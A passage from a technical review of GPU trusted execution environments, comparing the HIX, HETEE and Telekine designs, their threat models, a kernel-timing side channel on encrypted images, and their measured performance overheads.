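In HIX, the CPU enclave takes the measurements, and few prototypes had a better option. *Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that 34 of the 44 accelerator devices used in research on accelerator TEEs had no attestation. The survey lists HIX as having a hardware root of trust in the accelerator, which is hard to reconcile with HIX's unmodified GPU.

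### Redirected DMA and the single copy

SGX does not let devices access enclave memory by DMA, and copying large amounts of data over MMIO is slow. HIX therefore moves bulk data through a bounce buffer, as Graviton does. The operating system can still reprogram the IOMMU to redirect the GPU's transfers.

HIX does not prevent an attacker from redirecting a transfer, but it protects the data with authenticated encryption. The attacker gets only ciphertext, and the receiver stops if it detects substituted or replayed data.

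To set up the encryption, the user enclave and the GPU enclave attest to each other. They then agree on a shared key with the GPU through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets parties create a common secret over a channel that others can read. The user can also remotely attest the GPU enclave's code to confirm that it is the driver the GPU vendor supplied.

Wu, Tian and Kim (2023) object in *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* that designs such as HIX and Graviton must send the GPU a special kernel for the key exchange before they have a secure path to send it over. This seems less of a problem for HIX, because its GPU enclave can write directly to GPU memory over the protected MMIO path, which needs no key.

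Sharing one key among all three parties also means the GPU enclave doesn't have to decrypt the user's data, encrypt it again for the GPU, or copy it a second time. To send matrix A from the earlier example, the user enclave sends an encrypted request giving the data's size. Once the GPU enclave accepts, the user enclave encrypts A and places it in shared memory. The GPU enclave has the GPU copy the encrypted matrix directly into GPU memory, then launches a kernel that decrypts it there.

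Results return the same way in reverse. HIX splits large transfers into chunks and encrypts each chunk while the previous one is in transit.

The single copy is faster, but it gives the GPU enclave a key to every user's data. The GPU driver, which Graviton keeps outside the TCB, becomes one of the most sensitive parts of the system. Wu and colleagues estimate that including the driver adds 39,000 to 2 million lines of code to the TCB, depending on the driver. They also note that most commercial GPU drivers are proprietary, so moving one into an enclave may not be feasible. HIX used Gdev, an open-source CUDA platform.

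When several users share the card, the GPU enclave gives each one a separate GPU context with its own address space and key, and has to clear memory before giving it to another user. Wu and colleagues' comparison table lists HIX as having no isolation between GPU contexts. That understates the design, although the isolation depends on the enclave's driver setting up the contexts correctly.

### Killing the GPU enclave

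The operating system can't enter the GPU enclave, but it can still kill the enclave's process. An attacker might do this while a user's data is in GPU memory, then start a new driver and read what is left.

HIX blocks this by leaving the dead enclave registered as the GPU's owner in GECS and TGMR. No other software, not even a new GPU enclave, can then reach the card. The data stays in GPU memory until someone power-cycles the machine, which clears the GPU and the two tables.

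In an orderly shutdown, the operating system asks the GPU enclave to stop. The enclave then ends all GPU work, clears the data and returns the card. The users' enclaves receive a notice that they can no longer trust the GPU.

Graviton can recover from a forced shutdown without a reboot because its command processor erases a victim's pages before releasing them. In HIX, the only trusted software that can erase GPU memory runs inside the GPU enclave, so killing that one process makes the GPU unavailable to every user until the machine restarts. Jang and colleagues exclude denial of service, but an accidental crash of the enclave would presumably have the same effect, and GPU drivers are complex enough to make such crashes a practical concern.

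### How much the protection slowed programs down

No existing CPU had HIX's new instructions or its modified root complex, so the prototype emulated them and ran in a virtual machine on an Intel Core i7-6700. The hypervisor handled the new instructions and address checks, while an emulated PCIe port implemented the lockdown. Unlike Graviton's prototype, this one ran its enclaves in SGX.

The researchers tested HIX on a real but old GPU, an NVIDIA GTX 580 with 1.5 GB of memory, because Gdev did not support newer cards. They compared HIX with unmodified Gdev and averaged five runs of each test.

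The source of the overhead is clearest in the matrix tests, the largest of which used matrices of 11,264 × 11,264 integers. Adding or multiplying two of these matrices moves 1,452 MB between CPU and GPU, but for each number in the result, addition needs only one operation while multiplication needs 11,264 multiplications.

HIX added about 2.8 seconds to both operations, raising the time for addition from 2,081 to 4,881 ms and for multiplication from 44,919 to 47,770 ms. This more than doubled the running time of addition but slowed multiplication by only 6.34%. Jang and colleagues report a 2.5-times slowdown for addition, although the times in their chart work out to 2.35.

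A simple model captures this. Let T be the unprotected running time, D the amount of data moved, and c the added time per megabyte:

HIX running time ≈ T + c × D

Relative slowdown ≈ c × D ÷ T

In the large matrix tests, c is about 1.9 ms per megabyte, most of it spent on encryption and decryption. Graviton's emulation added about 2.6 ms per megabyte when copying 64 MB, though on different hardware and with different algorithms.

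The researchers also ran nine programs from Rodinia, a standard set of GPU benchmarks:

| Program | Data moved (MB) | Gdev (ms) | HIX (ms) | Change in time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pathfinder | 256.0 | 246 | 626 | +154% |
| Back Propagation | 159.8 | 325 | 590 | +82% |
| Needleman-Wunsch | 192.1 | 439 | 747 | +70% |
| Breadth-First Search | 49.6 | 209 | 270 | +29% |
| SRAD | 48.4 | 780 | 952 | +22% |
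| Gaussian Elimination | 64.0 | 2,466 | 2,420 | −2% |
| LU Decomposition | 32.0 | 272 | 219 | −19% |
| K-nearest Neighbors | 0.5 | 179 | 97 | −46% |
| Hotspot | 12.0 | 212 | 108 | −49% |

Pathfinder slows down the most because it moves the most data and does little computing with it. The three programs that move the most data each take about 1.5 to 1.7 ms longer per megabyte, close to the figure for matrices. Gaussian Elimination moves more data than Breadth-First Search, but it computes for so long that the overhead is negligible by comparison.

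HIX slowed the nine programs by 26.8% on average, the figure that later papers usually quote. That average includes three short programs that ran faster under HIX because it took less time to initialise a task, an advantage unrelated to the overhead of protection. Without those three, the average slowdown is about 59%. Neither average is much use for predicting another program's performance, because the result depends heavily on the ratio of computation to data moved.

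These percentages might also differ on a newer card. A faster GPU would shorten the computation and the decryption on the card, but not the encryption on the CPU, which could then take a larger share of the total.

Sharing the GPU added more overhead. With two users running programs at the same time, HIX was 45.2% slower than Gdev, and with four it was 39.7% slower. Each user's data needs its own encryption and decryption kernels, so the GPU switches contexts more often. Small pieces of data also leave much of the GPU idle during decryption.

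Four users' jobs on HIX took 2.99 times as long as a single user's job on unprotected Gdev when they ran in parallel, and 5.02 times as long when they ran one after another. Jang and colleagues expected NVIDIA's newer Volta generation to reduce the overhead because it can run several users' kernels at once in separate address spaces, but they did not test this.

### Physical access and other devices

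HIX leaves data unencrypted in GPU memory and relies on the CPU to keep other software away from it. Someone with physical access to the card can bypass the CPU. HIX has no trusted region of GPU memory. Graviton's GPU does enforce one, although Wang and Oswald describe both designs as lacking it.

An attacker with special hardware could also inject packets directly into the PCIe link, and the GPU would treat them as genuine. Locking the route does not prevent this, because the packets never pass through the CPU's address checks. Wang, Huang and colleagues list HIX among the designs vulnerable to physical attacks on both the accelerator's memory and the PCIe link.

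HIX also does not support PCIe peer-to-peer transfers, in which devices exchange data without going through host memory. Systems with several GPUs use these transfers for speed, but HIX supports multiple GPUs only if they do not use them. NVIDIA also lists PCIe peer-to-peer transfers as unsupported in the protected mode for its eight-GPU Hopper systems, which use NVIDIA's own NVLink connections instead.

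An attacker who controls the operating system might also exploit peer-to-peer transfers. They could program another device, such as a network card, to read the GPU's memory through its MMIO range. The request would bypass the page-table walker, and lockdown would only ensure that it reached the right GPU. Jang and colleagues state that peer-to-peer transfers are unavailable with HIX, but they do not describe a filter that would block a hostile one. The root complex could reject such requests, but two devices behind the same PCIe switch may be able to communicate without going through it.

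Like Graviton, HIX does not support demand paging. To support it, the GPU would have to encrypt each page before moving it to host memory and check it for changes when it came back. The HIX paper leaves this to future work because Gdev did not support demand paging.

An advantage of HIX over Graviton is that its CPU-based protection could work for other PCIe devices without changing them. In their talk, Jang and colleagues proposed separate enclaves for storage drives and other accelerators, but they tested only a GPU. Any of these uses would still require a CPU manufacturer to add the new instructions and address checks. Wu and colleagues cite such hardware changes as a reason that existing systems cannot adopt designs like HIX.

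## HETEE: a separate controller behind a PCIe switch

HETEE disconnects a GPU from the untrusted host and connects it to a second, trusted computer while a confidential job runs. It needs no new CPU or GPU chips. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019), a preprint, first described it as an addition to a single server. The published version, *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020), extends it to a whole rack of servers and changes the design considerably. (Zhu, Hou and colleagues are not the Zhu, Kim and colleagues who broke PixelVault.)

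The second computer is called the security controller. In the preprint, it has its own processor and memory and runs a customised Linux with the GPU driver, CUDA and machine-learning software such as TensorFlow. The host may also have a GPU driver, but that driver cannot reach the GPU during a confidential job.

The host, the security controller and the GPUs all connect to a programmable PCIe switch, Broadcom's ExpressFabric. The controller serves as the switch's management processor, connected through a dedicated port, and sets the routing tables that determine which devices are visible to each computer. Because the host does not control the switch, HETEE does not need the lock that HIX added to the CPU to stop the host from changing PCIe routes.

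### One job, from request to return

Suppose the owner of matrices A and B wants to multiply them on a HETEE machine. The owner first uses remote attestation to check the controller's firmware and system software, and agrees on a shared key with the controller.

The owner then asks for a GPU, and the controller sets up a task queue for the job. The queue is a region of the controller's memory that the switch maps into the host's address space, and it is the only interface between the host and the controller.

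If the host is using all the GPUs, the controller can send a high-priority request that forces the host to stop work on one. The controller then changes the routing tables to move that GPU from the host's devices to the controller's, and resets and wipes the GPU.

The owner's program arrives in the queue as an encrypted and signed command task. The matrices A and B follow as data tasks, either from the owner's machine or from the host's disk, where they can be stored encrypted. The controller checks and decrypts the tasks and starts the program as its own process. That process copies the matrices to the GPU, launches the multiplication and collects the result C.

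The GPU does no decryption in HETEE, because it and its driver are on the same side of the PCIe switch. Graviton and HIX both had to run decryption kernels on the GPU, which accounted for much of their overhead.

The controller encrypts C and copies it to host memory, and the host sends it to the owner. Once the owner confirms that the job is over, the controller ends the process and deletes the queue. It wipes the GPU again before the host or another job can use it.

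### Whether a reset makes a GPU trustworthy

The first wipe has to remove anything hostile that the host left on the card, and the second has to remove the owner's secrets. Zhu, Hou and colleagues compared several ways of cleaning an NVIDIA TITAN X with 12 GB of memory:

| Method | Time | What it clears |
|---|---:|---|
| CUDA call that destroys a context | 53 ms | Resources of the current context |
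| CUDA call that resets the device | 71 ms | Resources of the current process |
| Reset with NVIDIA's management tool | 975 ms | Local, shared and global memory; effect on the rest unknown |
| Purpose-written wiping code | about 94 ms | Registers, the same three memories, L1 and L2 caches |
| Power off | minutes | Everything |

The 94 ms is the sum of separate times for each kind of storage, and local and global memory account for nearly all of it. Zhu, Hou and colleagues suggest combining the wiping code with the CUDA calls. With both calls, this would take roughly 0.2 seconds and clean "most of known context contents". It would miss any internal queues and buffers that software can't address, and they concede that a more thorough method needs the hardware vendors' support.

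This compromise doesn't meet the design's own security assumption, which is that the GPU's firmware clears all internal state after a fundamental reset or a cold reboot, because running wiping code is neither. The preprint also gives good reason to distrust quick methods. It cites an earlier study of five clean-up methods in virtualised environments, four of which left sensitive data in global memory.

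Zhu, Hou and colleagues report that NVIDIA improved matters from its Maxwell generation onwards. They say their approach works on the TITAN X and the Tesla M40, but both are Maxwell cards, so this is weak evidence for a design meant to cover accelerators from any vendor. By 2020 they may have stopped relying on software alone. Class Central's listing of their conference talk, *Enabling Rack-Scale Confidential Computing Using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*, includes an item on hardware support for secure reboot.

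Hostile code is harder to remove than leftover data, because a program that wipes the GPU only works if the GPU runs it correctly. HETEE assumes that the firmware fully controls the card and that malicious code on the GPU cannot block a reset from a trusted driver. Microcode of the kind that Zhu, Kim and colleagues planted should disappear when the controller's driver initialises the card, but malicious code in the card's BIOS would survive even a power cut, because the BIOS is in permanent storage.

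HIX measures a GPU's BIOS before treating the card as trusted. HETEE's attestation covers only the controller's firmware and software, because the design relies on the clean-up to make the GPUs safe. An administrator could therefore rewrite a GPU's BIOS undetected while the host controls the card, unless the card rejects unsigned firmware.

### The enclosure and what the host can still see

Data travels unencrypted between the controller and the GPU, so anyone who attached a PCIe analyser to the circuit board could record it. Wang, Huang and colleagues also list HETEE among the designs that leave plaintext in GPU memory exposed to a physical attacker. HETEE therefore depends on a tamper-resistant box around the controller, the switch and the GPUs.

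The preprint proposes existing techniques for protecting this box, but its prototype had none of them. The weakest is a rack with electronic locks, which does little against data-centre staff, who are untrusted in HETEE's threat model and would probably hold the keys. A wire mesh around the circuits is stronger, since it can detect someone opening the case and trigger a current that destroys the electronics. However, it would presumably make ordinary repairs difficult, such as replacing a failed GPU.

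HETEE hides much more of a job's timing than Graviton does, because the host's driver takes no part in the job. Zhu, Hou and colleagues say that the host sees only the total computing time and the intervals between uploads of encrypted data, and they left a full analysis of these leaks to future work. Their list seems to omit the sizes of the encrypted messages, which the host can see because it carries them. These leaks could matter for a service that handles one user's request at a time.

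### What the first prototype measured

The preprint's prototype was a server with two Intel Xeon processors, four Tesla M40 GPUs and a Xilinx Zynq board as the controller. The Zynq chip combines a small Arm processor with programmable logic, which the researchers used to build a fast AES-GCM encryption unit.

The HETEE researchers could not find a GPU driver and CUDA version for the Zynq board's Arm processor, so the board decrypted each task and sent it back to the host, where the driver, CUDA and TensorFlow ran. They also used an ordinary PCIe bridge in place of the programmable switch. They could use this prototype to measure the overhead of the longer data path, but it provided no protection and could not move a GPU from one computer to another.

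Zhu, Hou and colleagues argue that the results are conservative, because a real system would avoid the extra trip between the Zynq board and the host. This is true of the copying, but the prototype's GPU software ran on two server processors, and a real controller might have less computing power.

They ran six image-recognition networks with batches of 16, 32 and 64 images, and report an average throughput overhead of 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training. The inference average hides a wide range. The table gives HETEE's inference throughput as a percentage of an unprotected server's with the same number of GPUs:

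| Network | 1 GPU, batch of 16 | 1 GPU, batch of 64 | 4 GPUs, batch of 16 | 4 GPUs, batch of 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 60% | 94% | 39% | 79% |
| GoogLeNet | 74% | 94% | 50% | 87% |
| VGG16 | 87% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| ResNet50 | 99% | 95% | 61% | 93% |
| ResNet101 | 99% | 99% | 79% | 92% |
| ResNet152 | 93% | 97% | 88% | 94% |

AlexNet has the highest overhead for the same reason as Pathfinder did under HIX. Its input images are about as large as those of the other networks, but it has only 8 layers, compared with 152 in ResNet152, so it does little computing for each byte that passes through the controller.

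The 12.34% is also an average increase in time per image rather than a loss of throughput. Dividing the unprotected throughput by HETEE's, subtracting one and averaging over the 18 combinations of network and batch size in the single-GPU results gives exactly this figure. The average loss of throughput in the same data is 9.5%.

With four GPUs the average performance loss doubles to about 19%. Zhu, Hou and colleagues' conclusion that HETEE doesn't affect scaling is roughly right for ResNet152 but not for ResNet50 with batches of 16, which ran no faster on four protected GPUs than on two. The unprotected server sped up by more than 60% with the same change. All the GPUs share one controller, which may be too slow to feed them when the batches are small.

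Users who wait for a single answer would notice the overhead much more, because one inference took 121.4% longer on average than on the unprotected server. The detour between the Zynq board and the host made up 14.6% of the protected inference time, so a system without it would still take roughly 89% longer.

### Why the published overhead is so much lower

The 2020 version reports a maximum throughput overhead of 2.17% for inference and 0.95% for training. These figures are for ResNet152 alone, while the preprint averaged six networks. In the preprint, ResNet152 lost only 1% to 7% of its inference throughput on one GPU. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from reporting a single network that suits the design. The preprint has no comparable table for training, but the choice of network probably explains part of the drop in training overhead too.

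The rest may be a real gain from the new architecture. In the published design, the security controller keeps only a small set of security functions and no longer runs the GPU software. Separate microservers inside the device run the driver and machine-learning software next to the GPUs. The hardware also differed, and Wang, Huang and colleagues list HETEE's GPUs as a GTX Titan Black, a Tesla P40 and a Tesla V100, not the M40. The published figures don't separate these effects.

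### The price of avoiding new chips

The extra hardware is cheap compared with the GPUs. The preprint's estimate for a server with eight GPUs is $2,779, which covers a controller at $999, two switch chips at $590 each and two circuit boards at $300 each. That is 4% of the price of eight V100 cards, or 17% of the price of eight Tesla P4 cards, which are much cheaper. The estimate excludes the tamper-resistant box and predates the microservers.

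The amount of trusted software is a bigger concern. Zhu, Hou and colleagues wanted a small TCB, but the controller in their preprint has to run Linux, CUDA, TensorFlow and a driver for every type of accelerator, and they left trimming Linux for later. Wang, Huang and colleagues counted 1.4 million lines of code in NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver alone, and CUDA is closed source.

The preprint's controller also runs users' programs. Zhu, Hou and colleagues argue that tasks are unlikely to let an attacker take over the controller, because it accepts them only in a fixed format and processes them on the accelerators. But their example of a command task is a program that runs on the controller and calls the GPU. Only Linux containers separate one user's program from another's. A malicious user who broke out of a container could reach other users' decrypted data, and perhaps the switch.

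The microservers largely fix this. Hardware isolates each enclave from the others, the controller verifies an enclave when it starts, and its microserver and GPUs return to a secure state when it ends. A flaw in the GPU driver should expose only the job using that driver. The total amount of code may be no smaller, which supports Wang and Oswald's warning that TCB size alone is a poor way to compare the security of two designs.

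HETEE also assigns each GPU to only one job at a time, so a job cannot spy on another running on the same chip. It wipes the GPU between jobs. A large job can use several GPUs at once, but a small job still occupies a whole GPU, which wastes the capacity it doesn't need.

Programmers also have to adapt their applications by packing code and data into HETEE's tasks. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ccAI*, count this among the reasons such designs have not spread. Their own system puts a security controller between the PCIe bus and an unmodified accelerator, and leaves the application and driver unchanged inside a confidential virtual machine. They measured overheads of 0.05% to 5.67% on large language models. Like HETEE, ccAI still requires trust in the accelerator's firmware, and it needs a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines.

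HETEE has no such requirement. Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs, and HETEE is the only one they list for servers in which neither the CPU nor the accelerator has security features to build on. (Rui Hou, who worked on HETEE, is an author of the survey.) However, its protection ends at the rack. *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) criticises rack-level designs for this and proposes security controllers that work together across racks.

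## Telekine: timing leaks and fixed-rate command streams

Graviton and HIX encrypt the data passing between the CPU and the GPU, but the host can still see when each GPU kernel finishes. In February 2020, Hunt and colleagues showed that these times can reveal what an encrypted image contains. They also introduced Telekine, which sends commands and data to the GPU on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no information about the data.

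A year earlier, the group had argued in *Isolation and Beyond* (Hunt, Jia et al., 2019) that encryption would not be enough. A program may send the GPU a large batch of data and then exchange no messages until the GPU has finished, so anyone watching the encrypted traffic can measure how long the work took. The paper cited two attacks by other researchers that used execution times to recover AES keys from GPU encryption kernels.

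### Classifying encrypted images by their timing

The host forwards launch commands to the GPU and receives an interrupt when each kernel finishes, so a privileged attacker can work out every kernel's running time without decrypting anything or reading a GPU timer.

Image-recognition networks are good targets for this attack. A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers that respond to different features. In the simplest case, the GPU runs one kernel per layer. If a layer's running time depends slightly on the features it finds, the list of kernel times roughly describes the image. The attacker trains a second model, the timing model, to predict the image's class from this list.

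The attacker can train the timing model on their own images and doesn't need the victim's training data. But they would presumably need a way to run those images through the victim's network, for example as a customer of the same service.

Hunt and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet50, a 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network ran on an AMD GPU in MXNet, a machine-learning library. They used five-fold cross-validation, which means they split the data into five parts and tested the timing model on each part after training it on the other four. For single images, the results were:

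| Possible classes | Accuracy of the timing model | Random guessing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 33% |
| 4 | 42% | 25% |

With 30 classes, the timing model still did more than 1.9 times as well as guessing, or just over 6% accuracy. This is good evidence that kernel times depend on the image. But to get a reliable answer, an attacker must already know that the image belongs to one of a few classes, and the paper has no results for more than 30 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

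The attacker's timing model did little better than guessing when given only the network's total running time, so most of the information lies in how that time is divided among the kernels.

Hunt and colleagues suspect that the GPU takes a different amount of time to multiply by zero. They tested the attack on the trained network, which had no zero weights, a randomly initialised one with 0.2% zero weights, and one with all zero weights. The attack worked best on the random network and next best on the trained one, and was close to guessing on the all-zero network.

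This fits their explanation, because a network that always multiplies by zero should take the same time for every image. But it doesn't prove the explanation, because an all-zero network also discards the image in its first layer, so the later layers would show no differences between images whatever the cause.

Services often process images in batches, and batching might seem likely to blur the signal. To test this, the researchers made batches of 32 images from four classes. They took a set share of each batch from one main class and drew the rest at random from the other three. The timing model then had to identify the main class:

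| Share of the batch from the main class | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| 25% | 29.3% |
| 40% | 33.0% |
| 60% | 41.0% |
| 80% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 56.1% |
| 100% | 65.4% |

A batch from a single class leaks more than a single image because the differences add up over more operations and unusual images average out. The paper reports a gain of up to 64%, although the rise in accuracy from 42% for a single image to 65.4% for a batch is a gain of about 56%. In mixed batches, the advantage disappears once the main class makes up 60% or less of the batch. At 25%, all four classes are about equally common, so there is hardly a main class to find, and accuracy slightly above chance means little. A service that mixes many customers' images in one batch would therefore be harder to attack than one that batches a single customer's similar images.

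The attack also seems to depend on the hardware. Hunt and colleagues say it was "much less powerful on NVIDIA GPUs" in preliminary tests, but they give no figures. They also recorded completions through a function in the GPU's runtime, which was easier to monitor than the operating system's interrupt handling, so a real attacker's measurements might be noisier. These limits apply to this one attack, and a program whose running time depends more strongly on its data could leak more on any GPU.

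### Moving the application to the client

Telekine makes communication with the GPU data-oblivious, so nothing the host can see depends on the secret data. *Isolation and Beyond* (Hunt et al.) rejects random delays as a defense because an attacker can filter out the noise by taking many measurements.

If the application runs in a CPU enclave in the cloud, as Graviton assumes, the host operating system can learn from the enclave's behaviour as well as from the GPU's interrupts. In one attack on SGX, the operating system marks the enclave's memory pages as absent and records which ones the enclave tries to access. Programmers can rewrite an application so that its memory accesses reveal nothing, but this takes a lot of work and often slows the program down. Telekine cites Opaque, a data-analytics system in which hiding memory accesses made programs 1.6 to 46 times slower.

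Telekine avoids the problem by running the application and the GPU runtime on the client instead of in the cloud. The user already trusts the client, which doesn't need a GPU. The libTelekine library intercepts the application's GPU calls and forwards them over the network, a technique called API remoting. The CPU in the cloud runs only a relay, which passes messages between the network and the GPU.

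The relay is outside the TCB, and Telekine treats it almost as part of the network. As in Graviton, authenticated encryption and message counts expose any message that the relay changes, reorders or replays. The relay can delay messages or stop delivering them, but this reveals nothing about the data, because the client and the GPU follow the same schedule regardless of its content.

Unlike Graviton, Telekine does not need a CPU enclave. But the user needs a capable machine and a fast connection for as long as the job runs, and data stored in the cloud would have to travel to the client and back. Hunt and colleagues say the application could move to a CPU TEE in the cloud if a future one resisted side channels.

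### Two streams instead of one

Sending encrypted messages at a constant rate is an old idea, but applying it to a GPU raises two difficulties. First, the host can tell a kernel launch from a copy even when both are encrypted, because launches go through a command queue and copies use DMA. Second, a copy in an ordinary GPU stream starts only after the earlier kernels have finished, so its timing reveals how long they took.

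Telekine first reduces the application's GPU calls to two kinds of command, kernel launches and memory copies. This suits programs that reserve all their GPU memory at the start, because they can then run without further help from the host's driver. libTelekine pads every launch command to 320 bytes and splits or pads copies to one standard size.

libTelekine then replaces each of the application's streams with two GPU streams, an ExecStream for kernel launches and an XferStream for copies. The client keeps separate queues for copies to and from the GPU because the host can see their direction. When a time slot arrives and the relevant queue is empty, libTelekine sends a kernel launch that does nothing or a copy of dummy data. Hunt and colleagues call the two GPU streams together a data-oblivious stream.

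The XferStream never waits for the ExecStream. This removes the timing leak, but it also removes the mechanism that makes a kernel wait for its input. Telekine instead enforces the correct order inside the GPU, where the host can't observe it, using tagged buffers. Each tagged buffer is an area of protected GPU memory with a slot for a tag that shows whether the right data has arrived.

Consider the matrix program from earlier, reduced to three commands that copy matrix A to the GPU, multiply it by a matrix already there, and copy the result C back. If A fits in one standard copy, Telekine handles them as follows:

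1. libTelekine chooses a tagged buffer and a tag for A. On the ExecStream, it launches a small kernel called copy_in, which repeatedly checks the buffer for that tag.
2. On the XferStream, it sends A in encrypted form to a staging area in unprotected GPU memory. A second kernel decrypts A into the tagged buffer and writes the tag only after all the data is in place. The copy_in kernel then finds the tag and moves A to the address that the application chose.
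3. The multiplication kernel is next in the ExecStream, so it starts as soon as copy_in ends. The host had already seen its launch command go by in an ordinary time slot and can't tell when the work begins.
4. After the multiplication, a kernel called copy_out puts C into another tagged buffer and adds a second tag.
5. Meanwhile, the XferStream encrypts that buffer and copies it to the client in every scheduled slot, whether or not C is ready. The client decrypts each copy and checks the tag. If the tag is wrong, it discards the copy and waits for the next one.

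The client therefore learns that the multiplication has finished only by decrypting a message that looks the same as all the others. This can delay the result, because if C is ready just after a copy has left, it has to wait for the next one.

Applications sometimes also need to wait until the GPU has completed everything they sent. For this, Telekine inserts kernels that increase a counter in GPU memory, and copies the counter back to the client at regular intervals.

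### What a fixed schedule uses

As an example, Hunt and colleagues describe a schedule that launches 16 kernels every 3 milliseconds, and sends and then receives 4 MB every 6 milliseconds:

16 launches ÷ 0.003 s ≈ 5,300 launches per second

4 MB ÷ 0.006 s ≈ 670 MB per second in each direction

The system uses this capacity even when the application has nothing to send. A program that launches 100 kernels in a second still produces about 5,300 launch commands, of which 5,200 do nothing. The data rate is also more than five times the limit of 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second that the researchers set on their test network.

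The schedules in the Telekine experiments were slower. They all sent 1 MB in each direction every 30 milliseconds, or about 33 MB per second each way, which the paper gives as a total of 533 megabits per second. At that rate, a full day's traffic would come to about 5.8 TB, whatever the program did.

The launch rate depended on the type of program. Graph algorithms used 32 launches every 15 milliseconds, or about 2,100 per second. MXNet used 512 in the same interval, or about 34,000 per second, because neural networks run many short kernels. At 320 bytes each, MXNet's launch commands would add about 87 megabits per second, which the published bandwidth total seems to leave out.

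Without protection, training ResNet50 used about 20 MB of images per second, so real data could fill around 60% of the fixed-rate stream to the GPU. Training sends much less data back, so most of the stream to the client is presumably padding.

A small test program, used to show how the schedule affects running time, copied 16 MB to the GPU, computed for an adjustable time, and copied 16 MB back. At 1 MB per 30 milliseconds, the two transfers need at least 0.96 seconds. Telekine added 0.97 seconds (22%) when the GPU computed for 4.4 seconds, and about 1.1 seconds (a nearly eightfold overhead) when it computed for 0.14 seconds. The added time is thus almost constant and comes mainly from the schedule, much as HIX's overhead depended on the amount of data it encrypted.

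### What Telekine needs from the GPU

Telekine needs a GPU TEE that protects code and data in GPU memory and attests to its initial state, and Hunt and colleagues take Graviton as their model. The GPU must also have loaded all the kernels that the application will use by the time attestation ends. Side channels add further requirements, which Graviton's designers had not set themselves:

| The GPU has to | Otherwise an attacker who controls the host could |
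|---|---|
| Conceal when each kernel finishes | Calculate running times from completion interrupts |
| Accept launch commands that do nothing | See from the launch rate when the application is busy |
| Take commands from its queue at a steady rate | Watch the queue fill up behind a slow kernel |
| Switch off performance counters or refuse to report them | Read measurements of activity inside the GPU |
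| Prevent leaks between tenants, most simply by running one at a time | Run another program on the GPU and measure how the victim slows it down |

Hiding completions doesn't stop the application from working, because the tagged buffers tell the client when a result is ready.

The steady rate matters because the command queue is in memory the host can see. The host can't read the encrypted commands, but it can see how often they change. If the GPU fetched the next launch only after the current kernel had finished, the host could work out each kernel's running time. So the GPU must fetch commands at a fixed rate, discard the empty ones and store the real ones internally until it can run them. Its internal storage could fill up, so libTelekine can hold back real launches and send empty ones instead.

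Other researchers had already used performance counters as a side channel to identify websites from the way a GPU drew them. Telekine also needs unified memory switched off, because this feature lets the host move pages of GPU memory on demand and so reveals which pages a program uses.

The last requirement conflicts with one of Graviton's aims, which was to let users who distrust one another share a GPU. Graviton clears memory before another user receives it, but two programs running at the same time still compete for caches and processing units. Giving each tenant a whole GPU, as HETEE does, avoids this. Even separate GPUs may not be enough. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a second GPU in the same server to infer the length of a language model's answers by timing that second GPU's own reads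 of host memory.

Hunt and colleagues say the additions are easier to provide than the core protections of a GPU TEE, and they expect that firmware could do much of the work. Firmware is plausible for empty launches and concealed interrupts. Fetching commands at a steady rate is more demanding, because the command processor has to keep to the schedule and store pending work while it manages running kernels.

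The Telekine researchers implemented none of these protections in a GPU. *Private computation on public clouds* (Hunt, 2020), a dissertation from the same project, likewise distinguishes existing CPU TEEs from "proposed" GPU ones. The prototype used ordinary AMD cards because the researchers needed to divide the software stack between two machines, and AMD's is open source. To account for the time a GPU TEE would spend on cryptography, they had the relay decrypt the launch commands. The relay is untrusted in the design, so they could use the prototype to measure performance, but it couldn't protect anything.

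The paper also does not report running the image attack against Telekine. It bases its case for Telekine's security on the design argument and on the finding that total running time reveals little about an image. A test would have needed a GPU that hides completions and fetches commands at a steady rate.

### Costs for training, inference and graphs

The cloud machine had two Radeon RX Vega 64 cards, each with 8 GB of memory. In most tests the client was connected directly to it, with an artificial limit of 1 gigabit per second and a round-trip delay of 10 milliseconds. In others the client was a rented virtual machine in Dallas, the GPUs were in Austin, and the round trip took 12 milliseconds. The baseline was always an unprotected program running on the GPU machine.

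Training three image-recognition networks took 10% to 22% longer over the simulated connection. The researchers added Telekine's parts one at a time, which shows where the time went:

| Added to the unprotected system | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 | DenseNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| API remoting | +10% | +6% | +13% |
| API remoting and encryption | +15% | +7% | +16% |
| Full Telekine, with the fixed schedule | +19% | +10% | +22% |

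Telekine's published overhead of 10% to 22% applies to a user near the data centre. The fixed schedule accounts for only 3 to 6 percentage points. Most of the overhead comes from running the application far from the GPU, so it grows with distance. Training took 16% to 49% longer with a round trip of 30 milliseconds, which the researchers measured to an Amazon server, and 30% to 109% longer at 50 milliseconds.

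It also describes a version of MXNet that the researchers tuned for the network. They sent each pixel value as one byte instead of four and removed unnecessary waits for the GPU. Hunt and colleagues said in their conference talk that applications do not have to be modified for Telekine. Unmodified applications may run, but these results required changes to the library.

Inference is more sensitive to delay because a user is waiting for the answer. These are the times for ResNet50, in milliseconds:

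| Images per batch | Unprotected, simulated network | Telekine, simulated network | Unprotected, Dallas to Austin | Telekine, Dallas to Austin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 273 | 20 | 200 |
| 8 | 42 | 270 | 69 | 241 |
| 64 | 233 | 389 | 462 | 481 |
| 256 | 988 | 1,195 | not reported | not reported |

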